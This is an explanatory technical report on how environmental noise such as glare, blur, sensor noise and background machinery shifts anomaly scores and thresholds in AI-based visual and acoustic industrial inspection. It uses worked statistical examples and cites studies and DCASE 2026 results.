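# How Environmental Noise Causes Errors in AI Visual and Acoustic Inspection

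## What inspection systems decide, and what counts as noise

Automated inspection uses sensors and software to judge whether a manufactured part is defective or a machine is malfunctioning. In visual inspection, a camera photographs the part, and software searches the image for scratches, dirt, cracks or missing components. In acoustic inspection, a microphone records a running machine, and software searches the recording for sounds that a healthy machine of that type does not make. Older visual systems often matched images against templates. They needed closely controlled imaging and were sensitive to lighting and the part's orientation (Cheng, Cao et al., *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection*, 2025). Newer systems use machine learning, in which a model learns from example images or recordings what is normal, or what separates good from bad.

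The software works from a picture or recording of the part, which is also affected by the lamp, the lens, the microphone and whatever else was running in the building. Environmental noise can therefore change the software's decision about a part without any change in the part.

### From the object to the decision

*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual inspection system at the end of a pharmaceutical line. It inspects strips of five plastic vials, each containing 10 ml of liquid. A carousel grips each strip and swings it in front of a camera, and the software has half a second before the next set of pictures arrives. The software takes three frames of each strip and cuts each frame into 20 patches, four per vial, for a total of 60.

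A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each patch into 64 numbers, then rebuilds it from them. The engineers trained it only on pictures of good strips, so it should rebuild ordinary plastic and liquid well and a burn or a black spot badly. The anomaly score measures the mismatch between the original and rebuilt patches. It is one minus an index of structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. Each vial region has its own threshold, and the machine rejects the whole strip if a single patch exceeds its threshold. This rule lets few defects through, but a stray reflection in any of 60 places can cause a good strip to be rejected. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge the extra false rejections, and they retuned the thresholds to limit them. On a test kit of 141 defective and 120 good products, the system got 95.9% of its strip decisions right, a point estimate without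 a confidence interval.

*Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate* (Lugani, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) gives an acoustic example from the stock house of a blast furnace, where an ironworks prepares raw materials. Thirteen vibrating screens (large industrial sieves) run there under changing loads, at a sound level of about 95 decibels. The team placed a microphone about 5 metres from the row of screens. Software cuts the recording into clips of 1.37 seconds, starting a new clip every second, and turns each clip into a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of sound energy by time and frequency. A neural network compresses that picture into a short list of numbers. A statistical model of healthy operation then gives the clip a higher anomaly score the less probable those numbers are.

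Real faults were too scarce to test on, so the team and experienced plant staff staged them with ruptured springs and detached metal plates. When the threshold was set so that 1% of normal clips raised an alarm, the best version trained only on normal sound caught 64.4% of the faulty clips. At 0.1%, it caught 9.4%. At one clip a second, or 3,600 an hour, the 1% setting would produce about 36 false alarms an hour from healthy machinery, unless the software combined several clips before alerting anyone. After the team retrained the network on recordings from one faulty machine, it caught 89.3% of the faulty clips from the other machines at the 1% setting and 60.6% at the 0.1% setting. However, the fault recordings totalled only 400 seconds, and the results varied with the machine that supplied the training faults.

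Both routes end by comparing a score with a threshold. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the rules of a recurring research competition in sound detection, defines this comparison for an audio clip *x*. A model computes the score *A*(*x*), and the system declares the machine anomalous if *A*(*x*) > φ. The threshold φ is fixed in advance, so noise changes only the score.

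### Supervised classifiers and one-class detectors

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal and defective items. If the labels specify the type of defect, it can identify the type too. A one-class detector learns only from normal examples and scores how far a new item departs from them. Both systems above began as one-class detectors. Much of the literature calls these detectors "unsupervised". Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) consider the term misleading in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, because someone still has to certify that the training items are good.

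PatchCore, a widely used one-class detector for images, is set up using only images of good parts. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tested a version that describes each image by 784 patches and stores a sample of the patches from good images in a "memory bank". For a new image, the software measures how far each patch is from its nine nearest neighbours in the bank and uses the largest of these distances as the image's score. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores of the good training images, so about one in ten of those images scores above it.

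Factories often have to work like this because defects are rare. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of items in mass production may be faulty; a public data set from a Bosch production line has about 1.18 million entries and a defect rate of 0.6%. Bad parts are especially hard to collect at the end of the line, where many inspection systems stand, because earlier checks have already removed many of them. Engineers can damage parts on purpose, but that wastes goods, and some natural defects are difficult to copy.

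Defects also vary. Baitieva and colleagues report that most recent image collections contain four or five types, while a real line may produce more than 20. Shin and Lee (2026) point out in *Paired-Mixture Learning and Embedding Correction for Metadata-Free Anomalous Sound Detection* that the sound of a machine failure also varies, depending on the fault and on how the machine was running at the time. A classifier trained on past defects may therefore fail to recognize a new one.

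It is unclear how many faulty examples a supervised model needs to be worthwhile. Wheat and colleagues compared 14 detectors on simulated data. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, methods that don't use labels did best, while methods that use them improved sharply at around 30 to 50. For a test on real images, Baitieva and colleagues trained two supervised models with 1,000 defective images from VAD, a data set of one product from a real production line. The models scored 88.6% and 89.0% on AUROC, a ranking measure on which 50% is chance, only slightly above the 88.0% that PatchCore scored without any defective images. The simulated items consisted of two or ten clean numbers each, which may explain much of the difference between the studies. Baitieva and colleagues also suspect that artificial defects in the supervised models' training held them back.

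A one-class detector models only normal examples and scores how far an input departs from them. Cracks and worn bearings cause departures, but so do droplets and passing forklifts, and the score alone cannot distinguish the defects from the noise.

### What the errors cost

A missed detection is a defective part or faulty machine that the system passes as normal. The harm it causes depends on the defect. Wheat and colleagues contrast dangerous bacteria in food, which can put a customer in hospital, with a bubble in a coat of paint. Abbas and colleagues cite industry figures of $51 billion in warranty claims against car makers in 2023 and more than $21 million for a single contamination episode in chip production. The warranty total is at best an upper limit on the cost of missed detections, since it must include faults that no factory inspection could have revealed.

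A false alarm occurs when the system flags a good part or a healthy machine as faulty. False alarms send usable parts to scrap or to a second check. *Yantra AI* (2025) describes how false alarms on machines lead to unnecessary maintenance and disrupted schedules. Repeated false alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff lose trust in the system and may ignore correct warnings. Because defects are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the false alarm rate is low. If 0.6% of 10,000 parts are defective, a detector that catches every defect but flags 2% of the good parts raises 60 correct alarms and about 199 false ones.

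Practitioners disagree about whether missed defects or false alarms are worse. Baitieva and colleagues, who work at Intel and the car-parts maker Valeo, say that misjudging a defective part costs significantly more than rejecting a good one. Lugani and colleagues worry more about false alarms, since even a few can make staff abandon a monitoring system. For Wheat and colleagues, the answer depends on what follows the detector. A second inspection can catch the misses, which leaves false alarms as the main expense, but misses matter more when the product goes directly to the customer.

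Baitieva and colleagues therefore also report PG2, the share of good parts that a system clears when its threshold lets 2% of the bad ones through. On VAD, PatchCore's PG2 was 16.5%, so people would still have to check about five of every six good parts.

Misclassification means assigning any wrong class, so it includes both errors above. In a system with several defect classes, it also includes mistaking one defect for another, such as reporting a scratch as a burn. The bad part is still removed from the line, but the engineer may look for the cause at the wrong station. A plain one-class detector cannot confuse defect types because it doesn't identify them.

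### What counts as environmental noise

Environmental noise is any unwanted variation in an image or recording that comes from the surroundings or the capture equipment, not from the condition of the inspected object. Camera sensors add grain, and an out-of-focus lens blurs edges. Cheap chip-based microphones may have a worse signal-to-noise ratio and a narrower frequency range than industrial ones, according to *Machine Learning Framework for Audio-Based Equipment Condition Monitoring* (2025). Software that prepares the image can also add flaws. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), reflections and preprocessing artefacts at the image edge were the main reasons the system marked defects where there were none.

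Light and sound from the surroundings can both interfere with inspection. Reflections, shadows and drifting lamps change how the same surface looks. *Sequential PatchCore* (2025) shows a bump that the model found in the shaded area but partly missed where the light was almost too bright for the camera. For a microphone, the main source of noise is usually other machinery, and the microphone's position determines how much of it is picked up. A microphone close to the target and shielded from nearby machines picks up less noise, though a busy factory floor may have no suitable spot.

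Harmless marks are a borderline case because they are on or in the object itself. Handling leaves bubbles in the vials that Ferrari and colleagues inspected, and droplets stick in the narrow neck above the liquid. *Sequential PatchCore* reports false detections on surface impurities, and where an impurity was close to a real defect, the model's markings for the two merged. Such marks count as noise if they don't affect whether the part is acceptable, which depends on the product. For example, a speck of dust that is harmless on a bracket is contamination inside a vial.

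Many papers also use "noise" for mislabelled training data, such as defective parts among the examples labelled good. Environmental noise is different because it affects the image or recording of the part under inspection. It is also unintentional, unlike inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model.

### Terms and measures

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the wanted sound with that of the noise, in decibels: SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power). If the machine's sound has ten times the power of the background, the SNR is 10 dB. At equal power it is 0 dB, and if the background is four times as powerful, it is about −6 dB. (The 95 decibels in the stock house are a loudness level relative to a fixed reference, not an SNR.) Experimenters often set the SNR by mixing recordings. Shin and Lee added sounds from other machines, but their "signal" recordings already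 contained some background noise. An SNR of 0 dB in such a test counts only the added sound as noise, so the machine's real share of the mixture is smaller than the figure implies.

To make a log-mel spectrogram, software cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and measures the power at each frequency in each frame. It then sums the power into "mel" bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing, and takes the logarithm, so that a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as one from 10 to 100. In the stock house, each 1.37-second clip became a grid of 64 bands by 128 frames. Some detectors keep less detail. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) describes one that averages about a second of sound into a single column, which saves computing power but loses the timing of any click within that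 second.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions represented in the training data and those in which the system works. Acoustics researchers call it domain shift. It occurs, for example, when a factory changes its lamps after all the training pictures for a camera system have been taken. Noise is a common cause but not the only one, since a pump also sounds different when it runs faster. Researchers can imitate part of the problem with a corruption, an artificial degradation such as blur or added noise that they apply to test data at a chosen severity.

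AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a random defective item scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose two defective parts score 0.9 and 0.4, one normal part scores 0.5, and nine other normal parts score below 0.4. Pairing each defective part with each normal part gives 20 pairs, and the defective part scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 95%.

Partial AUC (pAUC) restricts the count to low false-alarm rates. With a limit of 10%, only the highest-scoring tenth of the normal parts is counted, here the single part at 0.5. One of the two defective parts scores higher, so the pAUC is 50%. Published values use different scales. By this count, random guessing would give about 5%, yet the baseline results of Nishida and colleagues range from 50% to 60%, which suggests they were rescaled so that chance is 50%. Lugani and colleagues report 39.6% for false-alarm rates up to 1%. Their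 detector is far better than chance, so they presumably did not rescale.

AU-PRO measures how well a detector marks each defective region. At each threshold, it averages the share of each region that the detector marks. It then averages these results over thresholds up to a stated false-alarm limit, which Baitieva and colleagues set at 30% of normal pixels. Suppose an image has one scratch of 1,000 pixels and another of 10, and at some threshold the detector marks all of the first and none of the second. It has found 99% of the defective pixels, but the average over the two regions is 50%.

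## How noise changes anomaly scores and causes errors

A detector's threshold is fixed, so noise causes an error when it pushes a good item's score above the threshold or a defective item's score below it. How often this happens depends on where the scores of good and defective items lie relative to the threshold and how much they vary.

### Three effects of noise on the scores

Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of good parts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of defective parts follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of the values in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. With the threshold at 2.05, the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(2.05), or 2.0%. The mean score of defective parts is 0.95 above the threshold,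 so the system misses Φ(−0.95), or 17%, of them. Real scores often have a long tail of high values, which changes the percentages but not the reasoning.

Now let noise change the scores while the threshold stays at 2.05.

In case A, noise makes the scores more erratic, raising their standard deviation to 1.5 for both good and defective parts. The threshold is then only 1.37 standard deviations above the mean score of the good parts, so 8.6% of good parts cause false alarms. More defective parts also score below the threshold, so the system misses 26% of them.

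In case B, noise raises every score by 1, perhaps because a dimmer lamp makes all parts look less like the training images. The false alarm rate rises to 14.7%, and the share of defects missed falls to 2.6%.

In case C, noise hides the defects, as glare can hide a scratch. The mean score of the defects falls to 2, while the scores of good parts don't change. The false alarm rate stays at 2.0%, but the system misses 52% of the defects.

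The table applies these rates to 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective.

| Condition | False alarm rate | Share of defects missed | AUROC | False alarms | Missed defects | Parts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 2.0% | 17% | 98% | 200 | 17 | 283 |
| A: wider scores | 8.6% | 26% | 92% | 850 | 26 | 924 |
| B: raised scores | 14.7% | 2.6% | 98% | 1,454 | 3 | 1,551 |
| C: hidden defects | 2.0% | 52% | 92% | 200 | 52 | 248 |

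Staff on the line see only the last column unless someone rechecks the parts. They would soon notice cases A and B, because the system flags three to five times as many parts as before. In case C it flags slightly fewer, which they could mistake for an improvement in production.

AUROC does not show the differences either. In this model it equals Φ(gap ÷ (spread × √2)), where the gap is the distance between the two means. Adding 1 to every score in case B leaves the gap at 3, so AUROC stays at 98% even though false alarms increase sevenfold. The shift would lower AUROC only if the test set mixed noisy and noise-free items. In an even mixture, AUROC would fall to 97%.

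Cases A and C have the same AUROC because dividing all the scores in case A by 1.5 gives the two bell curves of case C, with spread 1 and a gap of 2. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so every measure based on that order, including pAUC, is also the same. One case produces 850 false alarms and the other 200 only because of the threshold's position.

Real noise can combine these effects. If it raises all scores by 1 but also lowers the scores of defective parts by 1, the mean for good parts rises to 1 and the mean for defective parts stays at 3. The system still misses 17% of the defects, and the only visible change is that the false alarm rate rises to 14.7%. Raising the threshold to bring that rate back to 2% would cause the system to miss 52% of the defects.

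The effect also depends on how the detector calculates its score. Nishida and colleagues give contestants a baseline autoencoder that takes five consecutive frames of a log-mel spectrogram, each with 128 bands, and reconstructs these 640 numbers. Its score is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed numbers, averaged over the clip. If noise adds an independent random error with variance v to each number and the network doesn't reproduce that error, the average rises by about v for both healthy and faulty machines, as in case B.

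PatchCore responds differently because it scores an image by its largest patch distance. If 784 patch scores varied independently with mean 0 and spread 1, the largest would average about 3.2, and at a spread of 1.5 it would average about 4.8. Noise that makes patch scores vary more can therefore raise the image's score even if their mean stays the same. The real increase would be smaller than calculated here because neighbouring patches resemble each other.

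### How noise carries an item over a class boundary

A supervised classifier describes each item with numbers called features, such as a mark's length or darkness. It divides the space of possible feature values into regions, one for each class. Noise changes an item's feature values, and if the change moves the item across a boundary between regions, the classifier assigns it to the wrong class.

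The boundary is roughly flat close to the item, so only movement at right angles to the boundary brings the item closer to it. The margin m is the shortest distance from the noise-free item to the boundary, and the item crosses when it moves more than m towards the boundary. If movement in this direction follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the probability of a flip is Φ(−m/s).

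An item with a margin of 2 has a 2.3% chance of flipping when the spread s is 1, a 16% chance when s is 2, and a 31% chance when s is 4. If the margin is three times the spread, the chance falls to about 0.1%. With a single flat boundary and noise that has no preferred direction, the chance can't exceed 50%, because at least half of the movements lead away from the boundary.

Noise in one feature can cause more errors than the same amount of noise in another. Suppose a classifier calls a mark a burn if 0.8 × darkness − 0.6 × length is above some value, and a scratch otherwise, with both features in comparable units. Noise with a spread of 2 in darkness alone gives the score a spread of s = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and a mark with a margin of 2 has a 10.6% chance of changing class. The same noise in length alone gives s = 1.2 and a 4.8% chance. This difference would be missed if a test reported only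 the overall noise level.

Some noise shifts marks in a consistent direction. A lamp that loses brightness makes every mark look darker, which moves scratches towards the burn region and burns further into it. If this shift has size d, the flip probability for scratches becomes Φ(−(m − d)/s). With m = 2, s = 1 and d = 1, 16% of scratches are misclassified as burns, but only about 0.1% of burns with the same margin are misclassified as scratches. Confusions that run mostly one way therefore point to a steady change in the imaging rather than random grain.

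Margins also differ between items, and the borderline ones account for most of the errors. If half the items have a margin of 3 and half have a margin of 1, noise with s = 1 flips the decisions for 8.0% of them. Applying the formula to the average margin of 2 would give 2.3%, less than a third of the true rate.

The threshold of a one-class detector is the simplest class boundary. In the score model above, a good part with a score of 0 has a margin of 2.05.

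### Setting a threshold from normal data alone

Engineers who have no defective examples choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold at the matching percentile of normal scores. In the model above, the 90th percentile, which Abbas and colleagues used for PatchCore, is 1.28. This threshold gives 10% false alarms and misses 4.3% of defects. The 95th percentile gives 5% false alarms and misses 8.8% of defects, and the 98th gives the original 2% and 17%. On a real line, engineers know only the false alarm rate in advance, because they can't tell from normal scores where the defective scores lie.

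Even the false alarm rate holds only under certain conditions. One is that the scores come from normal items the model did not see in training, since models usually fit their training data better than new data. In a memory bank, for example, some patches of a training image may be their own nearest neighbours, at a distance of zero. A threshold based on such scores will be too low.

Engineers also need enough normal items to set the threshold. If they set it at the highest of n independent normal scores, the false alarm rate will average 1/(n + 1) over many possible samples. That average is about 9% with 10 items and 2% with 49. Even with 49 items, one calibration in 20 would produce a true rate above about 6%.

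Finally, the normal items must come from the conditions in which the system will work. In the contest that Nishida and colleagues describe, each machine has 990 normal training clips from an original condition and ten from a changed one, such as a different load or different background noise. If a team sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for all 1,000 clips, 50 clips lie above it. All ten clips from the changed condition could be among them. The false alarm rate would then be 5% across the training data but 100% in the changed condition.

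Zhang and Li (2026), in *Robust Train-Normal Calibration for First-Shot Machine Sound Anomaly Detection*, came close to this outcome. They entered four systems in the contest for Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University. Each combines scores from several pretrained audio models, which they first put on a common scale:

z = (score − median) ÷ interquartile range

Zhang and Li calculate the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) from normal training clips. A few extreme clips hardly affect either number. The systems then subtract a penalty from a clip's score if it is very high but a second model does not confirm that the clip is unusual. The threshold is the 95th percentile of normal training scores, so about 5% of normal clips should trigger false alarms.

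On the development recordings, the four systems wrongly flagged 77% to 91% of healthy clips from the changed condition. In the bell-curve model, a threshold at the 95th percentile produces such rates if healthy clips' scores rise by 2.4 to 3.0 spreads, roughly the distance between the scores of good and defective parts in the example above. However, the sample may have been small. All the rates Zhang and Li report for this test are multiples of 1/35, which would be unlikely with several hundred clips.

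The corrections helped only a little. Without the penalty, the systems' starting point flagged 97% of these healthy clips. Another version reduced the figure to 71%, but Zhang and Li rejected it because its pAUC fell from 59.0% to 57.0%. They conclude that unstable scores among the highest-scoring normal clips, and differences between conditions, limit these detectors more than a lack of powerful models does. The results support this conclusion, since larger combinations of models scored 0.598 on the contest's overall measure, while the best submitted system scored 0.614. But their own calibration is a weak remedy for the problem they identify, as it raised that measure only from 0.612 to 0.614.

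### Threshold failures in the DCASE 2026 results

Nishida and colleagues require each system to use one preset threshold for both conditions but let the teams choose it. Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events (DCASE, 2026) published the recall and precision of 173 submitted systems and two baselines on five machines: a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a dust collector. Recall is the share of faulty clips that a system flags, and precision is the share of flagged clips that are faulty.

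Fourteen systems from six teams flagged every clip on all five machines. This gave them a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, because half the clips in the test were faulty. One of the organisers' two baselines flagged every clip on four machines and most clips on the fifth. In a factory where 1% of recordings came from faulty machines, flagging every recording would give a precision of 1%.

The scores of these systems could still be useful. One of the fourteen reached an AUROC of 87% on the dust collector and finished 32nd overall, because the official ranking ignores the threshold. Even the winning system had trouble on that machine. It flagged all 100 faulty clips but also 65 of the 100 healthy ones, a precision of 61%.

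Eight systems from two teams made the opposite error, with recall of 4% or lower on every machine. Four of these systems, by Zhang and Li, had recall from 0% to 3.3%.

These low figures need careful interpretation because the published numbers appear to be averages over the two conditions. A recall calculated from all 100 of a machine's faulty clips would be a whole percentage, but one baseline has a recall of 61.61% on the toy drone. That matches the harmonic mean of 48% and 86%, and other entries fit the same pattern. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, so it stays close to the smaller number and is zero if either number is zero. A recall of 0% may therefore mean that a system caught nothing in one condition but something in the other.

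If this reading is right, the baseline's single threshold caught 48% of faulty clips in one condition and 86% in the other. The small percentages for the sewing machine imply that Zhang's and Li's systems each flagged five of the 200 clips, four of them correctly.

The same systems had flagged most healthy clips from the changed condition during development, so their thresholds had very different effects on the new machines. But the threshold was only part of the problem in the final test, because their AUROC there was between 54% and 61%. In the bell-curve model, a detector that weak would catch only about 7% to 11% of faulty clips at a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. A perfect threshold would have improved their recall by a few percentage points, but it would have made a large difference for the system that flagged everything despite an AUROC of 87%.

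A third pattern, nearly equal recall and precision, looks like success but may not carry over to a factory. In more than ten systems, the two measures differ by less than one percentage point on every machine. One system, for example, has 56% for both on the toy drone and 58% for both on the toothbrush. The measures are equal when a system flags as many clips as are faulty, which in this test is half. A threshold set from normal training data would be unlikely to flag almost exactly half the clips on all five machines. The simplest explanation is that the teams flagged the higher-scoring half of the test clips. On a line where 100 of 10,000 parts are defective, that rule would flag 5,000.

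The results are good evidence that detectors with informative scores can have useless thresholds, but weaker evidence that noise caused the failures. The machines in the final test were new to the teams, the changed condition could involve more than noise, and the teams had little reason to refine a threshold that did not affect their ranking. Zhang and Li describe their yes-or-no decisions as "diagnostic only".

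### Recalibration on site and its limits

To recalibrate a detector, engineers run known good items through the model under the current noise. They then use the resulting scores to set a new threshold or to recalculate the median and interquartile range in a formula like Zhang and Li's. This requires no defective parts or retraining.

When noise raises all scores equally, resetting the threshold restores the error rates the system had before the noise. In case B, the 98th percentile of normal items' scores under noise is 3.05. Setting the threshold there brings false alarms back to 2.0% and missed defects back to 17%.

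However, the new threshold suits only the new noise. If the noise stops and the threshold stays at 3.05, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but the system misses 52% of defects. Where noise comes and goes, engineers can keep a separate threshold for each condition if the system can recognize which condition applies. If the system has to use one threshold for equal periods with and without the noise, a value of about 2.78 keeps the overall false alarm rate at 2%. The system then misses 26% of defects on average, and 41% during the periods without noise.

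The calibration items must also be free of defects. Suppose an engineer calibrates on unchecked production parts, 1% of which are defective. The defective parts' high scores raise the 98th percentile from 2.05 to about 2.25, and the share of missed defects rises from 17% to 23%. Recalibrating on unchecked recordings from a slowly failing machine would be worse, because the threshold could rise as the fault worsens.

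In case A, recalibrating the threshold to 3.08 reduces false alarms from 8.6% to 2.0% but doubles the share of missed defects from 26% to 52%. Noise has made the scores of good and defective parts overlap more, and no threshold can reverse that. Repeated measurements can help if the noise varies randomly from one image or clip to the next. Averaging the scores of four images of each part would remove three-quarters of the variance added by the noise. At 2% false alarms, the system would then miss 28% of defects instead of 52%. Averaging does not reduce the error from a reflection that covers the same spot in all four images.

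Case C is harder to detect and correct. The scores of good parts have not changed, so recalibration returns the old threshold of 2.05 and gives no sign that anything is wrong. Engineers who knew about the problem could lower the threshold to 1.05, which would bring missed defects back to 17% but raise the false alarm rate to 14.7%, or 1,454 of every 9,900 good parts.

Staff can discover case C only by running known defective parts through the system under the same noise. Of 20 such parts, the model system would miss about three without noise and about ten with it. The test shows the loss only for the types of defect in the set. For example, glare that hides shallow scratches may leave burns fully visible. Restoring the original performance requires a clearer image or recording of the defect, or a model that relies on features the noise does not hide.

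## How noise in images hides or imitates defects

A faint scratch appears in an image as a small difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Random noise can produce a similar difference on an undamaged surface, while blur and glare can reduce the difference that a real scratch makes. The size of each effect depends on the light, the optics and the sensor.

### From light to pixel values

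Camera makers measure and report sensor noise using Standard 1288 from EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association. The standard models a single pixel. During an exposure, μp photons reach the pixel on average, and the sensor converts a fraction η of them into electrons, so μe = ημp. The electronics then turn the electrons into a number, the grey value, at a gain of K grey levels per electron. A pixel also collects some electrons in complete darkness, μd on average, so the mean grey value is

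μy = K(μe + μd)

Individual readings vary around this mean with a variance of

σy² = K²(σe² + σd²) + σq²

The term σe² is photon noise, also called shot noise. Even a steady lamp delivers photons at random moments, so the count differs from one exposure to the next. The variance of the count equals its mean, σe² = μe, in every camera, and better electronics can't reduce it. Dark noise, σd², includes read noise from the circuits that read out and amplify the charge, and random variation in the number of electrons that heat releases in the sensor. Heat releases more electrons in long exposures and at high temperatures. The last term, σq², comes from rounding to whole grey levels and equals 1/12 of a squared grey level.

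The signal-to-noise ratio follows from these terms. For cameras, EMVA defines it as a plain ratio of signal to noise, not in decibels:

SNR = μe ÷ √(μe + σd² + σq²/K²)

In good light, photon noise dominates and the SNR is close to √μe, so doubling the SNR takes four times the light. In very dim light, dark noise and rounding dominate, and halving the light halves the SNR. The gain K affects only the rounding term, so turning it up in dim light brightens the picture but amplifies the noise as much as the scratch.

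Pixels also differ permanently from one another. Some give a higher reading in the dark, and some respond more strongly to light. Engineers often call these differences fixed-pattern noise. EMVA prefers "nonuniformity" and considers the common name misleading because the differences do not vary over time. Averaging repeated images does not remove them. If they line up along a row or column of the sensor, they can look like a long, straight scratch. Unlike a real scratch, the line stays at the same pixels when the next part arrives. Engineers can remove much of the pattern by photographing an evenly lit blank surface and using that image to correct each pixel.

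An image can lose further detail after it leaves the sensor. JPEG compression divides it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding is usually coarsest for the finest patterns, so a faint hairline crack may disappear. Strong compression also leaves visible edges between blocks, which can look like defects on a smooth surface.

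Many detectors shrink the image to fit the model's input size. *Unsupervised Defect Detection for Surgical Instruments* (2025) gives the example of a bloodstain that covers 10 pixels of a 3,024 × 4,032 image. Shrinking the image to an eighth of its width and height would reduce the stain to less than a sixth of a pixel. The study's system avoids this by cutting the image into patches and examining each separately.

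Some cameras also denoise or sharpen images internally. Both processes mix neighbouring pixels, so the pixels' errors are no longer independent and the equations above don't apply. EMVA's *Release 4.0*, in effect since June 2021, added a separate module for these cameras.

### How much light a faint scratch needs

If light from a metal surface produces 10,000 electrons in each pixel, the photon noise is √10,000, or 100 electrons. A scratch that is 2% darker produces 200 fewer electrons per pixel, a difference of twice the noise. With a quarter of the light, the surface produces 2,500 electrons and the noise is 50. The scratch is then 50 electrons darker, which only equals the noise. Dark noise matters little at these levels, since adding 10 electrons of it would raise the total noise from 50 to about 51.

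A difference of 2 noise units is too small to show that a single pixel is part of a defect. On a flawless surface, noise alone makes about 2.3% of pixels at least that much darker than average, or 23,000 in every million.

Averaging over the scratch's area helps because the random errors partly cancel while the scratch's darkness does not. The average of n pixels has 1/√n of the noise of one pixel. For a scratch that covers 100 pixels, the noise falls from 100 electrons to 10, and the scratch differs from its background by 20 times the noise. With a quarter of the light, the difference is still 10 times the noise.

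Small defects gain much less. A four-pixel pit with the same 2% contrast stands out by 4 noise units in full light and by 2 in a quarter of that light. If the detection threshold is set at the pit's average darkness, the system catches half of such pits at both light levels, but the dimmer light raises false detections from about 30 to 23,000 per million defect-free positions.

The software also has to average over the right pixels. If a one-pixel-wide scratch crosses a 10 × 10 square, only ten of the 100 pixels are dark, and the square's average stands out by 2 noise units, no more than a single scratch pixel does. Averaging over just the ten scratch pixels gives 6.3. A detector that recognizes long, thin shapes can find scratches that would be missed by one that only measures the brightness of square patches.

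Real surfaces also vary from part to part. *ISP-AD* (2025), a data set from the inspection of screen-printed products, contains low-contrast defects only a few pixels wide on printed patterns that differ considerably between good parts. More light reduces photon noise but not these differences.

### Motion blur and defocus

A part moving at 500 mm/s travels 0.5 mm during a 1 ms exposure. If each pixel covers 0.1 mm, each point on the part smears over 5 pixels. *BlurryScope enables compact, cost-effective scanning microscopy for HER2 scoring* (2024) describes the same effect in a microscope that photographs tissue samples as they move. The blurred image is the sharp image averaged along the direction of motion, over a distance equal to speed times exposure time. At 5,000 µm/s and 7.8 ms, that distance is 39 µm.

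On the moving part, smear spreads a one-pixel-wide scratch over five pixels if the scratch runs across the direction of motion. Its contrast falls from 2% to 0.4%, which makes it 40 electrons darker than its surroundings, against a noise of 100 electrons. Averaging the five pixels in each row reduces the noise to 45 electrons, so the scratch stands out by 0.9 times the noise, compared with 2 times without smear. A scratch parallel to the motion loses contrast only at its ends.

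For X-ray inspection on a conveyor belt, *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* (Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues, 2024) states that the exposure must be much shorter than the pixel size divided by the belt speed. In the example above, that ratio is 0.2 ms. An exposure of 0.2 ms would reduce the smear to one pixel, but with the same lamp it would collect only 2,000 electrons per pixel. The scratch would then be at most 40 electrons darker against a noise of 45, or 0.9 noise units again. Shortening the exposure without adding light therefore gains little over averaging the blurred pixels.

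Defocus spreads each point over a disc. A disc 5 pixels across covers about 20 pixels, so a one-pixel pit keeps only about 5% of its contrast. A long, one-pixel-wide scratch keeps about a quarter of its contrast along its centre, whatever its direction. Defocus therefore makes small pits especially hard to detect. It can also affect only one area of a part, such as the far side of a curved surface.

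### Glare, shadows and marks on the surface

Glare occurs when a shiny surface reflects a lamp into the camera. It hides defects mainly by saturating the sensor, which has a maximum grey value. If a reflection is 30% brighter than this maximum, all pixels showing undamaged surface in that area have the maximum value, and a scratch shows only if it is more than 23% darker than its surroundings. The bright edge of the reflection may also resemble a scratch or a dent.

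Some reflections reveal defects, however. In the printed products of *ISP-AD*, most defects in the transparent top layer, such as scratches, show only in brightfield lighting, where the surface reflects light directly into the camera. Removing every reflection would therefore hide most defects in that layer. Printing faults show in darkfield lighting, where the camera receives only scattered light. The inspection system finds pinholes by shining light through the product.

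A shadow reduces the light, so faint marks inside it stand out less from the photon noise. For example, if a scratch with 2% contrast is twice as strong as the noise in full light, it is only as strong as the noise in a quarter of that light. The shadow's edge can also resemble a crack or the border of a stain.

Uneven light mainly affects the detection of broad defects, because a scratch still differs from the pixels beside it when the brightness changes slowly across the part. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) describes variations in shade and carpet faults that cover large areas with little local contrast. A lamp that is brighter at one end can hide a gradual change in shade or make a defect-free carpet appear to have one.

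Dust mostly causes false alarms. *Smart-Inspect* (2020), a system that inspects smartphone glass with a 16K camera, sometimes classified specks of dust as scratches or pits. The camera could show defects as small as 5 microns, and dust specks are easily that large. In other inspections, dust is itself a defect. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) tested software for checking particle-detector sensors at CERN. The software found 97.46% of anomalous images with a false alarm rate of 6.25%, but missed some that showed dust particles or small, light scratches.

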